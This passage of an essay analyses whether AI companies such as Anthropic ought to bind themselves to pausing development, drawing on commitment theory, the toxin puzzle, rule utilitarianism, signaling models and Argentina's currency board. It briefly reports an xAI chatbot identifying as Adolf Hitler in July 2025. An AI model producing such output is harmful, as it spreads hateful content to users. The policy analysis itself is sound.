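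They stress that the government in their example isn't short-sighted. It considers the whole future, knows what its policies will do and shares the public's goals. They attribute to Milton Friedman an older argument for rules, which depended on governments not knowing how strongly or how soon their policies would work. Better knowledge would have weakened that argument. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, emphasises that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, with no conflicting interests and no greedy ruler.

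The article gives two examples. In the first, a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood protection there. People know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best choice, so they build anyway, and army engineers put up dams and levees. The second example is patents. Once someone has invented something, the best policy is to let everyone use it freely. But a government that did this every time would soon have few inventions to share, so countries fix the length of patents in advance.

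One objection to applying this to AI companies is that rivals can't predict each other nearly as well. Kydland and Prescott answer a similar objection about the public by saying that their argument holds if people have some idea of how the government will respond to changing conditions, even if they can't forecast policy perfectly. Likewise, B needs only a fair idea of what A tends to do when a pause would be expensive. Neither the game nor the inflation example can show whether a real rival would slow down for a company it expected to pause.

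### Distorted judgement and long preparation

A's managers in the game are neither greedy nor confused, but many people who want AI companies to bind themselves worry that real managers will judge badly when the time comes. By then the company may have spent a billion dollars on the model, promised investors the revenue and watched a rival release something similar. All of this can affect how managers read an ambiguous test result, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic suggests that it does.

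The classic illustration of this worry is in Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors into danger, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Jon Elster, a social theorist who named a 1979 book after the story, examines the traditional view of such self-binding in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003). On that view, a person makes a calm decision to prevent emotional ones later. Elster also distinguishes strategic self-binding, which aims to influence other people, from the non-strategic kind.

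Ulysses' rope is non-strategic because the Sirens sing the same way whether or not he is tied up. A company that distrusts its own future judgement could likewise bind itself in private, for example by giving its board instructions that no rival sees. A private commitment would be useless in the game with B, where the promise works only if B knows about it.

The remedies also differ. If managers' judgement is the problem, the company could give the decision to a clear-headed outsider with no money at stake. But better judgement would not help A in this game, because an outsider who chose what was best for A at the time would also proceed, and B would know that and race.

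Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust, since the same captain gave the first order and later begs them to break it. In the story the answer is easy because Ulysses has learned nothing new about the danger. A manager who wants to lift a pause may be swayed by next quarter's revenue, or may have discovered that the test was faulty. The staff can't always tell which, so a rule meant to guard against bad judgement will sometimes block good judgement.

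A company may also want to commit early so that its staff can prepare. Suppose filters take six months to build and managers will decide about a release in June. If they wait until then to decide whether the filters are required, engineers won't know in January whether they will be needed, and other departments will have little reason to lend them people. If the filters are only half finished by June, managers will have to choose between a long delay and an unprotected release. A rule announced in January that there will be no release without filters gives everyone the same target. Anthropic's policy had this effect on the development of its classifiers, which needed help from many departments.

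The philosopher Michael Bratman has the best-known account of why plans matter in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), he regards people as planning creatures who can achieve complex goals together only if they take their plans seriously. For Bratman, this means they have a reason to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it.

If A's managers were perfectly honest and rational, and everyone knew it, there would be no distorted judgement to guard against. Staff would still need to prepare, but if they trusted their managers, they would need a clear plan more than a binding promise, and the plan could change whenever the facts did. But the game with B would not change. Honesty might even make A's position plainer, because if B asked what A would do, honest managers who were free to choose would have to say that they would probably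 proceed.

### Why keep the promise when the moment comes?

Suppose A's promise has worked and B has slowed down. A now gets 10 if it proceeds and 8 if it keeps its promise. Nothing A does now can change B's earlier decision, so it is hard to see why a rational company would choose 8.

Kavka (1983) isolates this problem in *The Toxin Puzzle*. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you really intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you pass, he will pay you in the morning. You keep the money even if you then change your mind and don't drink the toxin.

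The million is harder to win than it sounds. You know that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You therefore expect not to drink, and someone who expects not to drink doesn't really intend to. Planning to form the intention and drop it after midnight fails for the same reason. Kavka concludes that people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. In the puzzle, the money gives you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink.

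For company A, B's slowing down corresponds to the million dollars, and pausing corresponds to drinking the toxin. If A's managers know that they will have no reason to pause once B has slowed, they can't sincerely intend to pause, however much they would gain from intending to. The one large difference is that a company is free to look for ways to make breaking its promise expensive. In the story, your son suggests signing a contract to give all your money to your least favourite political party if you don't drink, but the billionaire's terms forbid any such arrangement.

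The philosopher Edward McClennen thinks a rational person should not need such arrangements. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), he contrasts two familiar kinds of chooser. A myopic chooser makes a plan without noticing that he will later want to abandon it, like a Ulysses who means to sail past the Sirens. A sophisticated chooser predicts the change of heart and works around it, like the Ulysses who has himself tied up. McClennen adds a resolute chooser, who adopts a good plan and carries it out.

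A resolute A that B trusts needs no enforcement, so it gets the full 8 points. A sophisticated A gets 7 if the legal and other machinery of a binding promise uses up 1 point. McClennen calls enforcement second best because it consumes resources, requires surveillance, takes away freedom and usually secures only partial compliance.

He argues against an assumption he calls separability, which is that at any point you should choose exactly as you would if you faced the remaining options for the first time, with no earlier plan. Most theories of rational choice take this for granted, but McClennen and another philosopher, David Gauthier, reject it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they hold that being rational means following the way of deliberating that serves you best overall, even if it sometimes requires an action that doesn't serve you best. People who deliberate this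 way can get the million, so McClennen and Gauthier think it is rational to drink the toxin. The encyclopedia notes that this conclusion lacks general support and that some philosophers consider it a flaw in the theory.

Another objection is that resolute choice may be impossible. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), McClennen himself sets out the worry that people can make resolutions but, when the time comes, will choose as if they had never made them, and so end up no better off than myopic choosers. According to Verbeek (2007), Elster similarly thinks people always choose what they prefer at the time, so resolve would not be enough for Ulysses and he needs a rope.

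Bratman's position falls between these views. He thinks a planner should ask how the decision will look once the plan is over, and should usually avoid changes to the plan that the planner will regret. This test works well against temptation, because managers who talked themselves into a dangerous release would probably regret it. But it gives much less support to the promise in the game, because a company that broke its word and collected 10 might not regret it.

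Resolute choice also leaves an AI company with the practical problem of convincing others that it will keep its promise. McClennen offers A a reason to keep it, but B can't tell whether A's managers are resolute, and even if they are, a different chief executive may be in charge when the decision comes.

### The charge of rule worship

The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart would have objected to a company pausing when proceeding was better. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), he argues that people should judge each action by its own consequences and treat moral rules as rules of thumb. He imagines a rule that gives the best result in 99 per cent of cases. He thinks it monstrous to obey the rule when you have worked out the consequences, trust your impartiality and know that breaking it would be better, and he calls doing so "superstitious rule-worship".

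Smart compares such a person to a sailor whose almanac is right 99 times in 100. The sailor has calculated the ship's position directly and found that the almanac is wrong this time, but steers by it anyway.

Smart does accept that people should rely on rules when they have no time to think or when their own interests are likely to bias their calculations. His example is an unhappily married man considering divorce, who will probably exaggerate his own misery and underestimate the harm to his children. A company deciding whether its most profitable model is dangerous is in much the same position. Smart could therefore support a pause rule to guard against this bias, as long as the managers really were biased.

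The sailor is a poor model for company A, however, because B changes its behaviour according to what it expects A to do, while the stars stay where they are whatever the sailor decides to trust. Kydland and Prescott open their article with the same distinction, arguing that economic planning is not "a game against nature" because people anticipate the planner. Although pausing is never A's best action on the day, A's promise to pause is valuable entirely because of its effect on B.

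McClennen takes a related reply from the philosopher John Rawls. Some rules summarise past experience, and anyone who knows better in a particular case can ignore them. Other rules define a practice, such as promising. People who take part in the practice give up the right to decide each case on its merits, because a promise they could drop whenever they found something better to do would commit them to little.

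Smart also discusses a promise to a friend dying on a desert island, who asks you to give his fortune to a jockey club. After your rescue, you realise that a hospital would do far more good with the money, and nobody else knows about the promise. Smart thinks you should give it to the hospital. His argument relies on secrecy, because breaking a promise that people know about would weaken their faith in promises, which he counts as a harm. A promise to pause is meant to be public, so his argument for breaking a promise hardly applies to it. Smart also admits that in practice he would probably keep the promise to his friend, which is some evidence that people can be as resolute as McClennen wants.

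Smart's challenge is strongest after B has slowed down. B's decision can no longer change, so proceeding is better for A if it considers only what it can still affect and nobody will penalize it for breaking its word. But B can foresee this, so a company whose managers reason as Smart recommends can't get the 8 points by good intentions alone. It has to arrange beforehand to lose more than 2 points if it breaks the promise. Proceeding would then bring it less than 8, and its managers could keep the promise simply because that was the best action available.

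## When a binding promise leads to the worse action

A company that has made its promise hard to break will keep it even when the promise has achieved nothing. In the game between companies A and B, the promise worked because B was certain to slow down in response. A real rival may not believe the promise, or may want to race whatever the other company does.

### The break-even chance

Let p be the chance that B slows down in response to A's promise. If A binds itself, it gets 8 points with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of 8p. If it stays free, B races and A gets 3. Binding itself is better only when 8p is greater than 3, so p has to be above 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. If the chance is one in two, the promise averages 4 points and A should make it, but if the chance is one in four, it averages only 2 and A should stay free.

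The threshold moves with the cost of pausing alone. Write L for A's score when it pauses and B races, which was 0 above. The break-even value is then

p = (3 − L) / (8 − L)

If A would keep most of its staff and influence during a lone pause, L might be 2, and promising would be the better choice whenever p was above 1/6, or about 17 per cent. If a lone pause did lasting damage, L might be −5, and p would have to exceed 8/13, or about 62 per cent. These thresholds also depend on B never slowing down for a company that stays free. If there is a one-in-ten chance that B would, staying free averages 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 points, and with L back at 0 the threshold rises to about 46 per cent.

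Nobody knows p for a real pair of AI companies. Karnofsky seems to think it is low for some, since he says that certain unnamed companies not far behind the leaders would see a lone pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Carlsmith warns that such pessimism can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt, whereas a company that credibly shows it will do its part makes cooperation more likely.

### Judging the policy and judging the act

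Suppose p is one half and ten companies in A's position each make the promise. In five cases the rival slows down and the company gets 8 instead of 3. In the other five the rival races and the company gets 0 instead of 3. The ten companies get 40 points in total, compared with 30 if none had promised, although half of them would have done better without the promise.

A critic can point to any of those five companies and correctly say that the promise forced a worse action. To judge the promise as a policy, the critic also needs to show how often such cases arise and how much is lost in them. When the time comes to pause, pausing is the worse action for all ten companies, because even the five whose rivals slowed down could get 10 by going ahead. Someone who judged each act separately would therefore reject the promise every time, even though the companies that made it are ahead on average.

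A policy that usually works can still be the worse choice if its rare failures are bad enough. Suppose nine rivals in ten respond, but a lone pause loses 50 points. The promise is then worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 50 = 2.2 points, less than the 3 for staying free. People who fear an AI catastrophe think losses on that scale are possible, so the case for a promise depends heavily on how much harm a lone pause would do.

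Carlsmith also mentions that a company might drop out of the race because it wants to follow the rule it hopes everyone in its position would follow, even if it does not expect them to. If each leading company instead races because it expects the others to race, they all turn out to be right about each other. But a company that drops out only to follow such a rule still pauses alone, and gets whatever L turns out to be.

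### A less careful company takes the lead

METR warned in 2023 that safety policies could backfire if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones went as fast as they could. A lone pause can do harm in this way only if rivals are close behind, keep going, and build more dangerous models than the pausing company would have built.

Rivals are close enough that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial", Freedom Bunker reported. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, though he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake. A company that pauses alone and wants to stay ahead can provide only a few months of that extra time.

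The claim that rivals' models would be more dangerous is harder to establish. In Carlsmith's example, dropping out while the other side rushes raises the risk of extinction from 50 per cent to 60. These figures count only the danger from whoever builds superintelligence first. Carlsmith notes that your own rushing may add to the danger from theirs, because one project could fail even if the other did not. If both sides built superintelligence and their failures were fully independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 80 per cent. Dropping out would then cut the risk to 60 per cent, even though the less careful side would win.

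Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the difference between companies hardly matters. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that no team using anything like today's methods could build superintelligence without causing a catastrophe, and that even the more cautious companies are reckless. If the risk is close to 100 per cent whichever company wins, keeping a careful one in the lead achieves very little. Their evidence of low standards includes a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that was identifying as Adolf Hitler in July 2025. But that example also suggests that some companies are much less careful than others, and the objection to a lone pause depends on that difference.

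Critics of Anthropic's rewritten policy reply that a company is careful because of what it does, so one that drops its precautions to keep up with a careless rival is no longer careful. Suppose A's models carry a 50 per cent risk when it takes its time, but 58 per cent when it hurries enough to stay ahead. If B's carry 60 per cent, the world gains only 2 percentage points from having A win. A company that hurries can still keep some safeguards, as Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 protections, so it may remain somewhat safer than its rival. But anyone who defends racing on these grounds has to count the risk from A when it hurries.

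### Lost influence and lost access to leading models

A company that falls behind may also lose influence over how others behave. Amodei's "race to the top" strategy depends on that influence to spread responsible practices through competition for staff and customers. Karnofsky adds that the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw.

Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which leads others to do the same. He points out that Amodei admits a company can race to the top from second place, or from a tie for first. If so, a company that loses first place by pausing may keep most of its influence, though it probably wouldn't if the pause left it years behind.

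Pausing could leave safety researchers without access to the most capable models, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in those. But a company that pauses can still study the models it already has for as long as they resemble what its rivals are building. Carlsmith thinks a company that dropped out of the race could probably put more of its resources into safety research and share the results, though it would fall behind the frontier. Amodei, as quoted by The Indian Express, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, researchers could work for some time without a new model.

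According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, but continued smaller-scale research. Dozens of engineers had already moved from expanding capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. So a pause can give safety researchers more help. Anthropic's six-week delay is too short, though, to show how a year without a new model would affect a company's revenue, recruitment or reputation.

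Anyone who relies on the argument from influence also needs to say when it no longer applies, because a company could use it at every level of danger and so never pause. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in various future circumstances, but he does not want Anthropic to commit to one now.

### A trigger that fires on weak evidence

Tests for dangerous abilities produce false alarms, and a company that has promised to pause must pause for those too. Anthropic's precautionary activation of its ASL-3 safeguards may have been a response to a false alarm. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single line that models would cross early enough that serious risk could still be prevented, but late enough that campaigners would have a realistic chance of getting governments to act.

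Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 9 of those but also 18 of the 90 harmless ones. A company that pauses for every flag pauses 27 times, and two-thirds of those pauses are false alarms. If each pause does 1 unit of harm and each release of a dangerous model does c units, this rule does 27 + c units of harm, because the test misses one dangerous model. Releasing every model does 10c units. The pause rule therefore does less harm if c is more than 3, even though most of the pauses are unnecessary.

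Managers who investigate each alarm may do better than the rule. Suppose they correctly dismiss 9 of the 18 false alarms, but commercial pressure leads them to dismiss 3 of the 9 real ones too. They pause 15 times and release 4 dangerous models, for a total loss of 15 + 4c. The rule does better whenever c is more than 4.

If a pause costs some months of revenue and a dangerous release could kill thousands of people, c is far above 4. If a pause also lets a careless rival take the lead, each pause does much more harm, and c may be close to 4 or below it. False alarms are therefore a serious objection mainly for people who think that a lone pause is dangerous. A company can also reduce the harm from false alarms by promising a short halt to check the result, as Anthropic did in 2023.

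### A safeguard the company cannot build

A company can also promise to stay paused until it has a safeguard that it cannot build, as Anthropic's old policy seemed to do with security against state-backed thieves. RAND thought that meeting its highest security standard would probably require help from the national security community. A company bound to such a standard might pause for years, even though nobody had decided that so long a delay was the right response to the danger.

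A safeguard may be achievable and still be the wrong one to work on. Karnofsky asks whether it is better to make a model highly resistant to jailbreaks on a few topics or somewhat resistant on many. He wants companies to reduce risk as much as possible per unit of "business pain", and fears that imposing large burdens for small gains in safety would provoke a backlash and discredit safety policies. A company that promises one particular safeguard settles such questions years before anyone has the evidence to answer them.

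But a model that needs a safeguard is still unsafe when that safeguard is unavailable. Carlsmith complains that people who admit humanity might need restraint to survive, but reject it anyway, are in effect planning to die in the scenarios where it is needed. He would require AI companies to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that they met clear standards. On this view, companies should not build a model when no one can build the safeguard it needs.

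Carlsmith proposes a law that would stop every company in a country. A promise by one company stops only that company, and its rivals then build the same kind of model without the safeguard. The reply therefore supports regulation better than it supports a unilateral promise. A company can avoid part of the problem by promising a result, such as a safety case that outside reviewers accept, and leaving the method open. That protects it from committing to the wrong safeguard, but does not help if no method can produce the result.

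### Karnofsky's test

Karnofsky concludes from these difficulties that whether a commitment is prudent depends on how confident its maker is of being able to describe one that would work out well across the situations in which it might apply. He has very low confidence that he could do this for a unilateral pause, because too much depends on the political climate, on what evidence of danger the company could provide and on who would find it convincing. When Anthropic's staff drew up their list of public safety goals, they asked in what circumstances they might regret having committed themselves.

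Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, apply a similar test to governments. They think a government is unlikely to regret a measure if, among other things, it has low costs or clear benefits even if the feared risks prove unlikely, and it does not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries. An unconditional pause by one company would do badly on both criteria. However, they are open to rules set in advance. If slowing down becomes necessary, they want the government to begin by specifying the thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks.

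Karnofsky's test can be strict or lenient, depending on what counts as good. If a commitment must lead to the best action in every situation, no promise to pause could pass in the game with B, because pausing is never A's best action when the time comes. The promise can pass only if one judges it by its average result, including its effect on B. A commitment that always led to the best action would help only managers with bad judgement, because those with good judgement would take that action anyway.

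Supporters of binding promises can reply that the conditions Karnofsky finds hardest to write down, such as the political mood and the strength of the evidence, are also the ones that managers with a stake in the outcome can most easily interpret in their own favour. Without criteria set in advance, it is hard to show afterwards that the company should have paused. Karnofsky has written down when he thinks pausing alone would be right, but the document is private, so outsiders cannot use it to hold Anthropic to account. He may adapt it for publication.

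Commercial pressure sometimes leads companies to misjudge or hide danger. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing hid the plane's limitations under pressure to catch up with its rival Airbus, and people died as a result. Boeing's engineers knew what they were hiding, whereas managers who do not know whether an AI model is dangerous may need less pressure to conclude that it is safe.

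Karnofsky and his critics may both be right about the same situation. When the future is harder to predict, a fixed rule will more often require the worse action, but managers deciding case by case can also more easily talk themselves into what they already want. Whether to make a binding promise then depends on which effect is larger.

### Temptation against uncertainty

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, work out this comparison for a person saving for the future. The person makes a plan now, but decides how much to spend only after learning how badly they need the money, which is represented by θ (theta). When planning, they give spending a weight of θ and saving a weight of 1. When the time comes to decide, they still give spending a weight of θ, but give saving a weight of only β (beta), a number below 1. The smaller β is, the stronger the temptation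 to spend.

Only the person knows θ, their level of need. If outsiders could observe and verify it, a contract could fix how much to spend at each level, and commitment would not conflict with flexibility.

Suppose the need to spend, θ, will be either 0.8 or 1.2, and β, which is lower when temptation is stronger, is two-thirds. A tempted person with low need weighs spending against saving at 0.8 to two-thirds. That is the same ratio as 1.2 to 1, so they make the same choice as an untempted person with high need. Amador and colleagues prove that when temptation is at least this strong, the best plan fixes one level of spending. If need varied more widely, between 0.5 and 1.5, some choice would be worth keeping until β fell to one-third. The case for commitment therefore gets stronger as temptation grows and weaker as needs become harder to predict.

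With a continuous range of possible needs, the best plan always includes a minimum level of saving. Under certain conditions, that minimum is the only rule, and the person is free to save more. The minimum applies even to people who say their need is exceptional. Everyone above a certain level of need gets the same amount to spend, because a tempted person with the greatest need would otherwise spend more than the planner would want at any level of need.

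Amador and colleagues extend their economic model to government spending caps and minimum-schooling laws. For an AI company, the temptation is to release too early, and the private information is what its staff know about an AI system that outsiders cannot check. The equivalent of minimum saving would be a minimum level of safeguards, which managers could exceed whenever they judged it necessary. Anthropic's commitment to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 has roughly this form. Under the economic model, managers would not have the freedom that defenders of judgement most want to keep, which is to go below the minimum when they believe a case is special.

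The comparison is loose because Amador and colleagues assume that the planner knows how likely each level of need is, whereas AI companies are unsure even what dangers to expect. The model also has no rival, so it can help to weigh biased judgement against a crude rule but cannot show whether a promise would make B slow down.

### Argentina's currency board

Argentina's currency board shows what can happen when a country keeps a strong commitment after its circumstances have changed. By late 1989, after more than a decade of high inflation and several failed attempts to end it, the country had fallen into hyperinflation. In April 1991 a new law created the currency board by fixing the currency to the US dollar and requiring the central bank, in principle, to back the money it issued with foreign reserves. This severely limited the government's ability to print money to pay its bills, and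 so removed much of the temptation in Kydland and Prescott's inflation example.

It worked quickly, according to the Independent Evaluation Office of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Prices were rising by 27 per cent a month in February 1991, a rate that would multiply them more than seventeenfold in a year. By May the monthly rate was 2.8 per cent. The table gives the office's annual figures for selected years.

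| Year | Inflation, December to December (%) | Change in output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 84.0 | 10.5 |
| 1993 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| 1995 | 1.6 | −2.8 |
| 1997 | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| 1999 | −1.8 | −3.4 |
| 2001 | −1.5 | −4.4 |
| 2002 | 41.0 | −10.9 |

From 1998 Argentina needed the flexibility it had given up by fixing the peso to the dollar. Russia's default frightened foreign lenders, the peso rose with the dollar, and in early 1999 Brazil devalued its currency. A country with a floating currency could have let it fall, making its exports cheaper. Argentina instead had to wait for wages and prices to come down, during a recession that lasted more than three years. It defaulted on its debt in December 2001 and abandoned the fixed rate in January 2002. By the end of 2002 output was nearly 20 per cent lower than in 1998, unemployment had passed 20 per cent and a dollar cost 3.4 pesos.

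The high cost of leaving the one-to-one dollar peg helped make Argentina's commitment to it believable, as the IMF's *Lessons from the Crisis in Argentina* (2003) explains, but it also trapped the country. By the late 1990s, 90 per cent of the public debt and more than half of what banks owned and owed was in foreign currency. When the peso fell to 3.4 to the dollar, each dollar of debt cost 3.4 times as many pesos to repay.

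IMF staff concluded that the case for keeping Argentina's fixed exchange rate was weak once inflation was low. That fits the savings model, in which a strict commitment makes less sense as temptation weakens or uncertainty grows. The staff thought Argentina should have abandoned the rate during a calm period, either between 1992 and early 1994 or between 1996 and early 1997. But the economy was doing well in those years, and the government and the public strongly supported the currency board. When a commitment depends on people believing it will last, even discussing whether to end it can be dangerous. By 1999 IMF staff were studying possible ways out but did not raise them with the government, partly because a leak might have set off a run on the peso.

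The currency board was only one cause of the collapse. It restricted printing money but not borrowing, and public debt rose from 28 per cent of output in 1992 to 62 per cent in 2001. Economists disagree about whether government spending, the fixed rate or the sudden loss of foreign capital was most to blame. An AI company could leave a similar gap if it promised not to release dangerous models but kept using them to build more capable ones.

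The collapse also does not prove that Argentina was wrong to adopt the currency board in 1991. The Evaluation Office writes that a decision made under uncertainty was not necessarily a mistake just because it failed, and that it should be judged by whether the chance of success justified it at the time. Growth averaged nearly 6 per cent a year from 1991 to 1998, and nobody can say with confidence what would have happened without the fixed rate. The stronger criticism is that Argentina had no workable way to leave the commitment once it had served its purpose.

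The IMF was deciding case by case whether to keep lending, and it did not do well either. Argentina missed its annual deficit targets every year from 1994, and the IMF repeatedly waived them. During 2001 the IMF raised its total commitments to $22 billion and kept paying out, even as its staff increasingly recognised that the debt, the fixed exchange rate or both could not last. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office recommended that in future crises the IMF adopt "stop-loss rules" from the start, with criteria for judging whether a strategy was working and when to change it. The office accepted that a more rule-based approach might not always produce the best outcome.

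## What a pause would signal, and to whom

Company A's promise to pause helps only if company B believes it, and B has little reason to, because a company that had no intention of stopping would make the same promise. A pause that has already begun is better evidence because it costs money, but it is weaker evidence if a company that cared only about money would have paused too.

### Costs that only some companies will pay

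*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how education could raise a worker's pay even if it taught nothing useful. In Spence's example, less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and more able workers are worth 2, but employers can't tell them apart when hiring. Each unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and a more able worker, who finds studying easier, half as much.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Able workers spend 0.75 to earn an extra 1, so they study. Less able workers would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise, so they don't. Employers then find that the educated workers are the able ones. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units sorts the workers. If it is lower, everyone meets it, and if it is higher, nobody does.

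Now replace the workers with AI companies. A serious company would accept large losses to avoid causing a catastrophe, and an unserious one would not. Let V be what a company gains if others believe it is serious. A signal separates the two when

cost to a serious company ≤ V < cost to an unserious company

Suppose V is 10. The costs in the table are invented.

| Action | Cost to a serious company | Its net gain if believed | Cost to an unserious company | Its net gain if believed |
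|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long pause | 6 | 4 | 14 | −4 |
| Short delay | 1 | 9 | 2 | 8 |

Only a serious company gains from the long pause, so anyone who sees one can conclude that the company is serious. Serious and unserious companies both gain from the short delay, so both would make it, and observers who realise this learn nothing. Neither company then gets the full 10, because observers don't change their minds. But if observers would assume that a company that didn't delay was unserious, both may delay anyway. Each then bears the losses from delaying, and observers still learn nothing.

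The more a company gains by looking careful, the longer it has to pause to show that it is serious. If a serious company loses 1 point for each month it pauses and an unserious one loses 2, a pause has to last more than five months to separate them when looking careful is worth 10 points, and more than ten months when it is worth 20. A company that is about to sell shares or negotiate with lawmakers may gain a lot from looking careful, so observers should expect a longer pause from it before they are convinced.

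Spence's condition also requires a pause to hurt unserious companies more than serious ones. That is plausible, because a serious company values the safety work it does during the pause, while an unserious one sees mostly lost time. But an unserious company can also lose little from a pause, for example if it is waiting for chips or its next training run isn't ready. Outsiders often can't tell such a company from a conscientious one.

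### Paying now and paying later

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can convince an adversary that it will fight. It can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which costs money whatever happens next. Or its leaders can tie their hands by making a public threat, which loses them support at home only if they back down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

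Pausing costs an AI company money immediately, while promising to pause constrains its later choices but costs nothing unless the danger arrives. A promise therefore seems a cheaper way for a serious company to prove itself, but it is weak evidence until then, because an unserious company can make the same promise at no cost.

Suppose a company gains the 10 points as soon as it promises to pause if a test finds a dangerous ability. If it breaks the promise, it loses 12 points through penalties and damage to its reputation. An unserious company would lose 14 by pausing, so it would break the promise instead. If the test is certain to find the ability, this company would lose 12 to gain 10, so it won't promise. But if the chance is one in two, it would lose only 6 on average, so it promises too. A heavier penalty doesn't solve this, because the company could always keep its promise and lose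 14, or 7 on average. No penalty can make the promise distinguish a serious company from an unserious one unless the chance that the test finds the ability is above 10/14, or about 71 per cent.

A promise to pause for a danger that may never arrive is therefore a weak signal of seriousness, even if it is binding. Anthropic made its 2023 promise before it had defined the levels of danger most likely to force a pause. By this reasoning, outsiders should have inferred less from the promise than many did, even leaving aside how easily the company could withdraw it.

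Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) apply a more detailed version of Fearon's distinction to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their version has four classes of costly signal. The examples in the table are about pausing.

| Class | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it backs down | Promising publicly to pause |
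| Sunk cost | At the start, with no way to recover it | Paying to cancel an order for chips |
| Instalment cost | Over time, with no way to offset it | Losing sales each month while a finished model stays unreleased |
| Reducible cost | At the start, but later gains can offset it | Moving engineers to safety work that also improves the product |

A real pause combines several of these. Lost sales add up each month, but a company that can end its pause at any time is committed only to the losses it has already taken. It may also recover some of the cost if the safety work makes its next model more reliable.

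It is harder to judge how much a published risk estimate reveals about a company. Careful and careless companies would both like to publish a reassuring estimate, and either can do so easily, so it is weak evidence of care. An alarming estimate is more believable because it can frighten customers and give lawyers something to quote. Any estimate also constrains the company slightly, because staff may later have to explain why the company acted against it.

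The CSET report treats Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 as an instalment cost, since the company gave up revenue it could not expect to recover. But Anthropic explained the decision in the middle of a long document on its website, and Imbrie and colleagues think the signal went largely unnoticed despite its cost.

### Governments

Above all, a government wants to know whether the danger is real. Williams and Freund thought a pause under Anthropic's old policy could have convinced others that the danger was real and prompted them to act.

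Karnofsky expected a much worse reception. In February 2026, he wrote that if Anthropic paused alone to raise the alarm, the company would look deluded and over-alarmist.

Both predictions are compatible with Spence's model. A company that pauses at great expense proves that it believes in the danger, but it may still be wrong. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the newest models are seriously dangerous. A company with a reputation for worrying would pause 90 per cent of the time if the models were dangerous and 60 per cent if they were not, so its pause should raise the official's estimate only to 14 per cent. A company known for dismissing such fears might also pause 90 per cent of the time if the models were dangerous, but only 5 per cent if they were not, so its pause should raise the estimate to 67 per cent.

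Anthropic is much closer to a company worried about AI's dangers. Its pause would therefore be weaker evidence of danger than the same pause by a company that had always played the danger down, unless Anthropic also published test results that officials could judge for themselves.

The political climate has also changed since Karnofsky wrote. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports growing calls in Washington for restrictions on AI development. An AI company that paused in December 2026 would probably seem less eccentric than it would have in February. No company has yet tested this by pausing and announcing that it had found a danger it could not manage.

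### Rivals and the offer of a truce

Rivals are more interested in what the pausing company will do next. If they want to slow down but fear being overtaken, a pause that requires a sacrifice should reassure them. Karnofsky expects some rivals to treat the pause as an opportunity, and adds that it would probably help them raise money and recruit staff.

Karnofsky argues that a company in the lead is better placed to propose a truce. It gives up the most if everyone stops, so others have reason to think its proposal is sincere. If a company in third place proposes the same thing, they may suspect that it wants time to catch up. Karnofsky also thinks rivals are more likely to accept a slowdown backed by regulation if they don't expect to win without one. A leader that pauses alone therefore weakens its standing to propose a truce and gives its rivals more hope of winning.

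This is a good reason for a leader to propose a truce before it loses its lead. It is a weaker reason never to give up any of that lead, because a company that keeps racing while it calls for a halt sacrifices nothing, and rivals can reasonably wonder whether it would stop even if they did. A short pause that uses up part of the lead might convince them without ruining the company's position, provided the company sacrifices enough to pass Spence's test.

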